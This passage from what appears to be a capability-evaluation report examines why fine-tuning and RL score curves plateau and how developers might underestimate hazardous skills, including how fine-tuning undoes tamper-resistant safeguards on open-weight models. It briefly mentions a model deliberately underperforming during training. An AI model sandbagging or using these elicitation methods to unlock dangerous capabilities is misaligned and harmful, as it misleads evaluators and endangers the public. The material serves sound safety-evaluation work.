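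Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints also reduces the noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Signal and Noise* (2025) that this usually improved forecasts of larger models' scores from smaller ones. In their pretraining experiments, tests whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds and data orders. Late checkpoints can therefore give a first estimate of the noise without extra training runs. But they all come from the same run, so they can't show whether the whole run was unlucky, and a learning rate close to zero will make their scores look steadier.

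### Tests that flatten the curve

A curve can also level off while the model is still improving because the test is limited, for example by wrong answer keys. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that can solve 70% of the tasks will score only about 60%. Heineman and colleagues found a sign of this in the multiple-choice test MMLU. They compared how far apart different models' scores are (signal) with how much one model's score fluctuates late in training (noise). Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio.

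Tasks that are much too easy or much too hard have a similar effect. Suppose 70 of the developer's 200 tasks are trivial for the model, 110 are far beyond it, and only 20 are within its reach. Its score can range only from 35% to 45%, even if training has brought many of the hardest tasks closer to being solvable. Few outcomes will change from one checkpoint to the next, so the confidence interval will be narrow and the developer may easily pass its equivalence test. If only 2% of outcomes changed and the gains and losses cancelled out, the upper bound would be 1.6 points. The developer has to look at results task by task to catch this problem. If few outcomes vary, it needs to add tasks of intermediate difficulty. Deleting the uninformative tasks may not help much. When Madaan and colleagues removed questions that did little to separate strong models from weak ones, the noise did not fall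 meaningfully.

A test's format can also keep scores near chance. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models scored 25.9% on MMLU when they had to choose a letter from four options, barely above chance. They scored 37.5% on the same questions when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each answer.

More finely graded measures can detect progress that a pass rate misses. One such measure is the probability that the model assigns to a correct answer, which can rise long before the model produces that answer unaided. Heineman and colleagues calculated a version of this for 30 tests, and on a set of short programming problems the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. Forecasts of a larger model's results improved on about 73% of the tests but got worse on others. A rising probability also doesn't guarantee that the model can do the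 task. The small Qwen models, for example, became better at predicting reasoning traces without solving more problems. If the probability is still rising while the pass rate is flat, the developer has a reason to train for longer and to write tasks that give credit for partial progress.

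## Late gains and sudden jumps after a flat stretch

A precise test can show that a score has stopped rising, but it can't rule out a later rise. Some fine-tuning runs stay flat for hundreds of training steps and then improve quickly. During the flat stretch, the model may succeed too rarely for RL to reinforce anything, or it may need to get many parts of the task right at once before its score rises. The training data may not yet cover everything the task requires, or the model may memorise its examples long before it learns the general rule.

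### Waiting for the first success

GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, updates the model based on differences in reward between several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ, and the model learns nothing.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a hazardous task on each attempt, and each training step uses 1,024 rollouts. It will succeed about 0.001 times per step, so the first reward will take about 980 steps on average. A 500-step run makes 512,000 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^512,000, or 60%. In that case, the reward curve would stay at zero and would not show how fast the model would learn after its first success.

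If a little SFT first raised the chance to one in 100,000, the first reward would come after about 98 steps on average, and only 0.6% of 500-step runs would end without one. In both cases, the model would almost certainly score 0% on a test with a few hundred tasks.

A few successes may not be enough either. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models to produce a particular 14-word film quotation, rewarding only the exact words.

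| Model | Produced the quotation before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Even Qwen2-7B stayed flat for about 40 steps before it improved. These models differ in more than their starting rates, but Clay and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, in which they first gave each model some SFT with the quotation in a fifth of the examples. Qwen3-8B then started RL at 42.8% and reached 100%, and Qwen3-1.7B started at 14.0% and reached 98.7%. Where a run stalls must also depend on its size. With 1,024 rollouts per step, a model with a 0.48% chance would succeed about five times per step, so a larger run might not have stopped at 10%.

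Rewarding partial progress can help when a model rarely succeeds. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on one competition mathematics problem. Rewarding only the right answer took the model from 3.9% to 10.2%, while also rewarding correct intermediate steps took it to 92.2%. They tested only this problem, and they knew its solution well enough to write an accurate scoring scheme. A developer may not be able to do that for a dangerous task.

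### A flat stretch of 450 steps

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest plateau followed by a jump. The researchers tested whether RL could teach a model to solve problems it had never solved, using a programming task based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game. The model writes a program that sorts robots by the strips of coloured tape they carry. In the main experiment, the program had to accept only robots whose tape contained a given sequence of colours. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in its pretraining data.

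Their model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. They trained it on 742 problems, with 768 rollouts per step, and compared three reward schemes:

- With a reward only for programs that passed every test case, the model made no progress.
- With a reward for the share of test cases passed, partial credit rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every case.
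- With partial credit first and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then shot up to nearly 100%.

The 450 flat steps took roughly 32 hours at the reported speed of about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 chips. The learning rate was constant, so a falling rate can't explain the plateau or the jump. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family. They also found it when they trained the small Qwen model to write simulations of bouncing balls, where the score on the training problems jumped to about 70% around step 200. A developer who had planned only 150 steps would have reported a plateau near zero.

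The jump came earlier when the researchers stored successful attempts and showed them to the model again when the same problem came up, but this slowed improvement after the jump. Letting the model see which test cases its program had failed also made the jump come earlier, but it made training less stable.

Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial-credit stage, but only some puzzles worked. The model almost completely mastered the target problems after practising on recognising colour patterns, but still scored low after practising on about equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers. Someone choosing practice tasks for a dangerous skill could easily pick the wrong ones and conclude that the model can't learn it.

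Not every plateau ended. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a model that initially never solved a graph-search task. Finer-grained rewards, incentives for more varied attempts and better ways of assigning credit to individual steps all failed. Adding easier examples to the training data worked without changing the algorithm. Finer-grained rewards therefore help only on some tasks, probably those where a partly correct answer is a step towards a correct one.

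### Tasks that need many steps to go right

A score can also jump without any sudden change in the model. Suppose a task requires the model to get ten independent steps right. If it succeeds on each with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Chance of no successes on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 30% |
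| 70% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 11% | Almost zero |
| 95% | 60% | Almost zero |

If each doubling of the training data adds ten points to the per-step rate, the model improves steadily, but its whole-task score stays under 1% for the first doubling, then reaches 11% after the third and 35% after the fourth. One more point per step adds only 0.02 points to the whole-task score when the per-step rate is 50%, but about 4 points when it is 90%. A model can therefore score zero on a cyber range, a simulated network that takes many stages to break into, and still have substantial skill at each stage.

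Long chains also make RL harder, because a reward for the final result doesn't show which steps were right. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed this mathematically in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, using a simplified model that can already perform each operation but has to learn to apply a series of them in the correct order. The model can learn short chains from the final reward alone. Beyond a critical length, the learning signal at the start of training shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. SFT on the worked steps avoids this problem.

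In practice, developers usually train on problems of mixed difficulty, and Huang and colleagues show that the gaps in difficulty determine the shape of the curve. Suppose each group of problems has chains R times as long as those in the group before. If R is small, such as 2, the model starts to make progress on longer chains while it is still improving on shorter ones, and the overall score climbs fairly smoothly. If R is large, the model masters one length and then spends a long time near zero on the next. Its success rate on that next length then rises from 1% to 99% comparatively fast. In the theory, the duration of the flat stretch grows as a power of the number of possible states in the problem, while the rise takes time roughly proportional to chain length.

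During the flat stretch, training on the short problems keeps improving the model's internal features even though its score on them is already near 100%. This brings the model closer to solving the long problems, but no score shows the progress. Experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths gave similar results. When the training data had large gaps between lengths, scores on the longer numbers either stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or never rose. The proofs cover a one-layer network on an idealised task, so they explain how such a plateau can arise but not how long it would last in a real run.

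RL can train a model away from the right approach. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), whether RL makes an intermediate choice more or less likely depends on the chance of final success if the model makes that choice, divided by the chance if it does not. Suppose a model completes a task 1% of the time with the correct laboratory method, because it carries the method out badly, and 3% of the time with a crude shortcut. The ratio for the correct method is one-third, so RL makes the model use it less, and more training of the same kind may not help. An outsider who first taught the model to carry out the method properly could raise the ratio above one and reach a much higher success rate.

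### Covering every part of a task

In SFT, a late gain can come from the last missing pieces of knowledge. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the coupon collector's problem, a standard puzzle in probability. Someone receives one random coupon at a time and wants a complete set of n. If all coupons are equally common, this takes an average of

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

draws, which is roughly n ln n. Most of the wait is for the last few. With one coupon missing, each draw has only a 1/n chance of supplying it.

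In the coupon-collector model of learning, each training example teaches one of several separate concepts, and the learner can generalise fully only once it has seen them all. With 50 concepts, this takes about 225 examples on average.

| Training examples | Average share of concepts seen | Chance of having seen all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | Almost zero |
| 100 | 87% | Under 1% |
| 150 | 95% | 7% |
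| 200 | 98% | 40% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 89% |

If every test task requires all 50 concepts, the score stays at zero until the set is complete, then jumps. If each task requires only one concept, the average score follows the middle column and flattens without a jump. Most real tests would fall in between. Each new example adds the most to EDL, the measure of information learned, as coverage nears completion.

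A pretrained model would already have learned many of the concepts, which shortens the flat stretch, but real concepts differ greatly in frequency, which lengthens it. In the invented case from earlier sections, a safety-critical detail that appears in one of every 5,000 examples has a 20% chance of being absent from all 8,000 training examples. Another few thousand similar examples might not supply it. A developer can reduce this risk by asking experts to list the task's components and checking that the training set covers each of them several times.

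### Grokking in small networks and large ones

Grokking is a long delay between memorising the training data and learning a rule that works on new data. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right, but they did badly on new examples for a long time before abruptly becoming almost perfect on those too. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed that such networks end up using a method based on Fourier components, which are waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also found that this method develops gradually before the test score jumps.

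Sun and colleagues also use the word "grokking" for their RL results, but the two patterns look different in training logs. In grokking, the training score is near 100% while the held-out score is still low, whereas in their RL runs the training score was also near zero during the flat stretch. A developer who sees a flat held-out curve can therefore check the training score to learn whether grokking is possible.

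Researchers still don't know how often grokking happens in large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that it is largely confined to artificial set-ups. Researchers have produced it in other kinds of data, but mainly by starting the network with unusually large weights. *Too Big to Think* (2025) looked for it in transformers trained on arithmetic. Accuracy reached about 98% on problems like those in the training data but stayed at 0% on a held-out combination of numbers, despite prolonged training.

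Two studies report something similar to grokking during language model pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, memorised different groups of data and generalised from them later, at different times. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena. Averaging over many groups or phenomena could hide such delays, because performance on some would be rising while performance on others was flat. Neither study involved fine-tuning, which uses far less data and may repeat each example many times, so they are weak evidence about how a fine-tuning plateau will end.

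The delay also depends on the training method. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that changing the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay in a simple form of linear regression. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) removed the delay in several tasks in *Let Me Grok for You* by first training a smaller model and copying its input embeddings, the numbers that represent each input, into the larger model. A developer who suspects grokking can therefore try other settings as well as training for longer.

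### Whether the jump is in the model or the metric

A related dispute concerns sudden jumps in performance as models get larger. As Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) recount in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Wei and colleagues (2022) used "emergence" to describe tasks on which models perform no better than chance up to some scale and then suddenly improve. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that these jumps come from the choice of metric. An all-or-nothing score such as exact match can jump even if the model improves smoothly, as in the ten-step task above, while a continuous measure such as the probability of the correct answer would show the smooth improvement.

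Later results suggest that the metric explains only some jumps. Snell and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct answer on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and still saw a long flat stretch followed by a rise. They cite two other groups with similar findings. The Manufactoria experiment is also hard to explain by the metric alone. In the run with partial credit throughout, the finer-grained score levelled off while the rate of full solutions was still below 0.01%. The model found a working strategy only after the researchers changed the reward and trained it for hundreds more steps.

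Snell and colleagues point out that the all-or-nothing score often matters most for policy uses. This includes release decisions, since an exploit either works or it doesn't.

### Using fine-tuning to predict a jump

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast jumps from models that had not yet made them. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four tests on which the larger models had risen above chance. They measured each checkpoint's strength by its pretraining loss L, where lower is better, and described performance as

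Score = B + A × max(E − L, 0).

B is the baseline score, A is how steeply performance improves, and E is the loss at which it starts to improve. Fine-tuning on the task raised E, so that weaker models rose above the baseline, and more fine-tuning data raised it further. The researchers modelled this shift as

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants estimated from the results. To predict when an ordinary model would show the skill after seeing only a few examples in its prompt, they extended the formula down to that number of examples.

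They fitted the formula to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and checked it against the larger models. On all four tests, it predicted the pretraining loss at which the jump occurred to within 0.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They then removed the strongest 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to see how early they could have made a good prediction.

| Test | How far ahead, in pretraining compute |
|---|---|
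| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed, probably because of noise, but the predictions on either side of it succeeded. In a harder trial, the researchers used LLaMA 2 models, which solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a programming test. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model that large existed, so they couldn't check the prediction.

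The method forecasts future models, but its formula also implies that a single model's effort curve can rise late. For example, if L = 1.90, E(D) = 1.70 + 0.03 ln D and A is 100 points per nat, the model stays at the baseline until E reaches 1.90, at about 800 examples. It then gains about 2 points with each doubling and is 7 points above the baseline at 8,000. A sweep from 100 to 800 examples would therefore show no gain over three doublings.

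Snell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Forecasting across a fourfold increase in compute gives little warning compared with the thousandfold forecasts OpenAI reported for skills that models already show. The models they used differed only in size and amount of pretraining, so the formula might fail for another architecture or training method. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change in the model or brings out a latent skill. They also warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well where a model has to combine many skills, as agents do. Many of the most worrying cyber tasks require combining skills in this way.

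### Looking for early warnings

When a model's pass rate is flat, a developer can check other measures for signs of a coming rise. Each of these measures has worked in some conditions and failed in others.

| Measure | Can rise before a jump when | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | The model is learning parts of the answer | Small Qwen models predicted 29-trace-style reasoning better without solving more problems | RL runs with no successes, because the weights barely change |
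| Partial credit | A partly correct answer leads towards a full one | It rose on the harder Manufactoria puzzles, but full solutions never came | Tasks with no meaningful partial solution |
| Success on each step | The task is a chain of known steps | One step stays close to impossible | The difficulty lies in choosing or combining the steps |
| Pass@k | The model already succeeds occasionally | Qwen3-1.7B sometimes produced the film quotation but stalled at 10% | The Manufactoria model scored zero in 128 attempts and later mastered the task |
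| Internal measures | Testers know which mechanism to look for | Error rates are largely unknown | The model uses a different mechanism |

Partial credit probably gives the most useful warning for long tasks, but it can rise a lot without leading to success. In one experiment, Clay and colleagues first trained a model to avoid the correct answer to the competition problem. RL with partial credit then raised the model's average reward to about 0.6, but the model never gave the correct answer in 128 attempts.

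A developer learns more from the success rate on each step than from the average across steps. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on nine steps and 1% of the time on the tenth. Its average is 85.6%, which would imply a whole-task rate of 21% if every step were equally hard. The true rate is 0.6%. But if a few good examples taught the model to do the tenth step as well as the others, the rate would rise to 60%. By finding the weakest step, the developer can see both why the score is low and how an outsider might raise it.

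Pass@k can detect rare skills but usually misses extremely rare ones. A model that succeeds on 0.48% of attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. If it succeeds on one attempt in a million, that chance falls to 0.013%, and even 128 attempts at each of 100 independent tasks would produce a success only about 1% of the time. In RL, a developer can also count the successes at each training step. A run with no successes hasn't tested whether the model can learn from success, however long the run has lasted.

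Internal measures could in principle detect progress while every score is flat, as they did in Nanda and colleagues' small networks. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* reports that changes in the routes training data took through the model tracked its later performance on downstream tasks, and that measuring them took almost no extra computation. Muckatira and colleagues found that internal representations of grammatical concepts became more predictive only after generalisation, so this measure can confirm the change but not warn of it. To use such measures for a hazardous biology or hacking task, testers would first have to work out what the relevant mechanism looks like inside the model, probably by studying a model that already has the skill.

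## Plateaus caused by the training recipe

The Manufactoria model in the previous section improved only after Sun and colleagues changed its reward, so the recipe had caused the plateau. Other parts of a recipe can also cause one, including the data, the settings and the way an RL run searches for solutions. Training for longer often doesn't remove the cause, so a developer has to change the recipe to find out whether the score can still rise.

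### Five common bottlenecks

| Bottleneck | What the developer may see | A change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow or repeated data | The score on training tasks keeps rising while the held-out score stays flat | Add tasks from a different source and make fewer passes |
| A badly chosen learning rate | Too low: the loss is still falling slowly when the run ends. Too high: the loss jumps about and seeds disagree | Repeat the run at several higher and lower rates |
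| Too few trainable parameters | Training and held-out scores level off together | Use a larger adapter, or train all the weights |
| A reward that can't tell good answers from better ones | Nearly every attempt earns the same reward, though experts still see differences in quality | Grade on a finer scale, or use harder tasks |
| RL that stops trying varied solutions | Attempts at the same task look alike, and pass@k falls for large k while pass@1 rises | Make more attempts per task, or use settings that favour variety |

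These signs are only hints, because training and held-out scores can also level off together when the learning rate is too low or the model has little left to learn. The tests in the last column are more informative. If a change raises the held-out score by more than the noise, the old recipe was limiting the model. If the score stays flat, the developer has learned only that this particular change didn't help. The curve could also be flat because the model deliberately underperformed during training.

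The reward problem is easiest to see in GRPO, which gives each attempt at a task an advantage of

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and makes attempts with positive advantages more likely. If every attempt passes, all the advantages are zero, just as when every attempt fails. Suppose a grader only checks whether a laboratory plan reaches the right result, and the model passes 95% of the time. With eight attempts per task, all eight will pass on 66% of tasks. Some of those plans may be much more practical than others, but the model can't learn the difference from this reward.

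### ProRL and BroRL

The clearest example of a recipe plateau comes from ProRL (2025), a recipe for running RL for thousands of steps. It limits how far the model can drift from a frozen copy, called the reference model, and periodically replaces that copy with a newer version. It also discards tasks on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores with this recipe rose steadily at first but levelled off after thousands of steps.

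Liu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had 3,000 steps of ProRL. One run kept ProRL's 16 attempts per problem, and the other used their new recipe, BroRL, with 512. The table gives average pass@1 scores.

| Training after step 3,000 | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.69% | 52.00% | 61.29% |
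| ProRL | 225 | 56 | 62.08% | 52.26% | 62.10% |
| ProRL | 535 | 134 | 62.02% | 52.74% | 61.45% |
| BroRL | 134 | 123 | 62.85% | 53.48% | 62.82% |
| BroRL | 191 | 174 | 63.03% | 54.20% | 63.09% |

After 123 hours, BroRL was ahead of ProRL's 134-hour scores in all three areas and was still improving. It also used the chips better, generating 72 attempts per second compared with 37 under ProRL. Of those attempts, 62% were useful for training, compared with 41% under ProRL.

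More attempts help because they are more likely to include rare correct solutions. If the model has a 1% chance of using a certain correct approach, that approach will be missing from 85% of groups of 16 attempts but only 0.6% of groups of 512. When it is missing, RL reinforces whichever other solutions worked, and the rare approach can lose probability to them. Liu and colleagues analysed a single, simplified update mathematically. They found that the answers in the sample always push the total probability of correct answers up, while answers outside it can push the total down. For an answer with probability p and N attempts, the expected size of that outside effect depends on

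p²(1 − p)^N,

which shrinks quickly as N grows. In their simulation, small samples made some correct answers less likely over time, and very large samples removed these losses.

Scores on real tasks rose by only 1.3 to 2.2 points over the starting model. Nearly all the mathematics gain came from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the score rose from 49.6% to 57.5%. Scores on two of the other five mathematics tests fell slightly. The programming result is more convincing because scores rose on all four tests. Liu and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage of 0.33 points for BroRL across more than 10,000 problems. But their significance calculation covers variation between problems, not between training runs, and they report only one run of each recipe.

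They also raised the learning rate and reduced the number of problems per step when they increased the attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more attempts. They tried only two group sizes, and on a few tasks neither recipe helped consistently. ProRL's flat scores are also weaker evidence of a plateau than they look. Liu and colleagues say that gains grow roughly with the logarithm of training time, and going from 3,000 to 3,535 steps is less than a quarter of a doubling.

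At step 3,000, more of the same training would have added little, but a developer who stopped there would have been wrong to conclude that RL had nothing left to add. Still, a two-point gain would not close the 19-point gap in the invented case. Whether a better RL recipe could add much more depends on what RL does to a model.

### Whether RL adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RL mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds.

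In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 5.5% and its pass@256 is about 96%. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

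The held-out pass@1 curve nearly flattens after step 150, at less than half of the 69% that the original model could reach with 256 attempts. On a dangerous task, an outsider who can easily check results, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it works, could get that 69% without any training. Repeated data may also have contributed to the plateau. At 128 problems per step, the run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, and the training score kept climbing long after the held-out score had slowed.

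Yue and colleagues give several reasons to think that the trained models had learned little new. On AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 problems given enough attempts, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The original models' successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the original model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Raising the trained model's temperature did not close the gap with the original model, so less random sampling does not fully explain the trained model's loss of variety.

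They also tried 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8. This raised pass@128, but the original model still did better. The run lasted only 220 steps, and they left open whether much larger RL runs could overtake the original model.

Later work has confirmed part of this account. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses were concentrated on problems the original model rarely solved. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems preserved the rare solutions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from RL experiments, reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem, so it is little evidence by itself.

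Other researchers have found conditions in which RL does extend what a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model almost never solved before RL. An answer counted only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

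Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides had studied tasks of different difficulty. Pretraining covers mathematics and programming well, which leaves less for RL to add, and RL fails if the problems are far too hard. Zhang and colleagues used tiny models and artificial tasks, so their experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a frontier model. But Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria result supports the same conclusion.

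Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, changed the recipe for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every problem 256 times to find problems at or just past its limit. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 worked solutions from a teacher model and continued with RL. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

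The teacher supplied solutions, so this doesn't refute the claim that RL alone adds little. Yue and colleagues had themselves found that training on a stronger model's reasoning raised scores at every number of attempts. But an outsider could easily add 60 worked solutions. Further pretraining is another option. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work in which a model that had levelled off under RL was able to improve again after more pretraining on text with many examples of useful reasoning habits.

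Part of the disagreement comes from treating pass@256 as the limit of what a model can do, even though it usually misses extremely rare successes. If RL raised a success rate from one in 10,000 to 50%, some researchers would call the result a new ability and others a rare one made reliable. An outsider would benefit either way. A developer can plot the starting model's pass@k for a large k beside the pass@1 curve. A wide gap is a sign that a better recipe could raise pass@1 considerably, but a narrow gap doesn't rule out further gains, as Cai and colleagues' results show.

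### When fine-tuning only appears to fail

Safety researchers have mistaken the results of weak training recipes for the limit of what fine-tuning can bring out. Some have tried to build safeguards that keep working after someone fine-tunes an open-weight model. They test a safeguard by fine-tuning the protected model and checking whether the harmful behaviour or knowledge returns. If the score stays low, they may conclude that fine-tuning has failed to recover it.

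Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two of these safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, mostly using the kinds of fine-tuning that the safeguards were claimed to resist. Repeating the same tests with different random seeds was enough to overturn some conclusions. The published results fell within the range of the new runs, but the most successful fine-tuning runs brought the protected models close to the level of unprotected ones. The results also changed when the researchers used standard training software instead of the original teams' code, or made small changes to ordinary settings.

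*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) had already tested one of the safeguards against 28 attacks, mostly fine-tuning with different settings. It described the method as the first to hold up under the tests it considered, but those tests missed settings that other researchers would consider routine.

Some later evaluations repeat each run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five models for each condition, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Seeds made a larger difference in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which compared two safeguards, RepNoise and BECON, after harmful fine-tuning. In one test, RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three seeds, while BECON stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise looked safer than BECON only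 with the first seed, which was the one used for the main results.

*TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of measuring it only before and after. Evaluators have also trained for longer. One evaluation fine-tuned a relatively small model for 10,000 steps, which the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates cost about $200. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how many steps larger models would need.

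### Plotting the best of several recipes

A developer can reduce the risk of a recipe plateau by running several different recipes and plotting the highest score at each level of effort. In the notation from the start of this report, the best-of-recipes curve is

S*(e) = the largest S(r, e) among the recipes r that the developer has tried.

Effort needs a unit that makes sense for every recipe. Money works reasonably well if it includes expert labour as well as computing. In the invented case, suppose each worked example costs $50, so 500, 2,000 and 8,000 examples cost $25,000, $100,000 and $400,000. The developer then tries three more recipes at the same budgets.

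| Recipe, in the order tried | $25,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT | 38% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| SFT with retuned settings and a larger adapter | 37% | 42% | 43% | 43% |
| RL with a pass-or-fail reward | 12% | 29% | 45% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with partial credit | 33% | 46% | 52% | 52% |
| **Best at each budget** | **38%** | **46%** | **52%** | |

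The original recipe's score did not improve when its budget rose from $100,000 to $400,000, but the best-of-recipes curve rose 6 points, or 3 per doubling. Three more doublings at that rate would take the model to 61%, just over the 60% threshold. The newest recipe raised the highest score by 7 points, more than either of the previous two had, so the developer has no reason to think that a fifth recipe would add nothing.

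As with checkpoints, the developer should choose the best recipe on the validation set, then measure it on the final test with new seeds. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs differing only in their seeds scored substantially higher than a typical single run, especially on small datasets. An outsider can train several times and keep the best model, so the developer shouldn't report only the average across seeds. It should also retest its own best model on fresh tasks and report that score.

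### How many recipes are enough

No fixed number of recipes is enough, and a handful establishes little. Suppose the developer's and outsiders' recipes are independent random draws from the same pool. After m recipes, the chance that the next one beats all of them is 1/(m + 1), which is 20% after four recipes and 5% after nineteen. If M outsiders each try one recipe, the chance that at least one beats the developer's best is M/(M + m). If the developer tries five recipes and a hundred outsiders try one each, at least one outsider will do better about 95% of the time, though perhaps by a tiny margin.

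When recipes are tested against a threshold, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound on the share of recipes in the pool that could cross it. If five recipes all fall short, that share could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If twenty fall short, the upper bound is 14%.

Even these figures are too favourable when all the recipes come from one team, because the recipes tend to share data, code, graders and habits. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms on their 2,000 training problems, and held-out pass@1 ended between 23.8% and 28.1% each time. These six results provide little more evidence of a limit in the model than one would, because the runs shared the same problems, batch size and reward, and the original model could already solve 69% of the held-out problems in 256 attempts.

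Developers learn more by changing a major part of the recipe each time, such as the source of the data, the reward, the number of trainable parameters or how RL explores. The way methods are combined can matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared recipes on checkpoints from throughout a model's pretraining. Among recipes that used one worked solution per problem, a method that ran SFT and RL concurrently had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint, ahead of SFT alone, RL alone, and the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL. A developer who had tried only those three would have underestimated the model's capability at every checkpoint.

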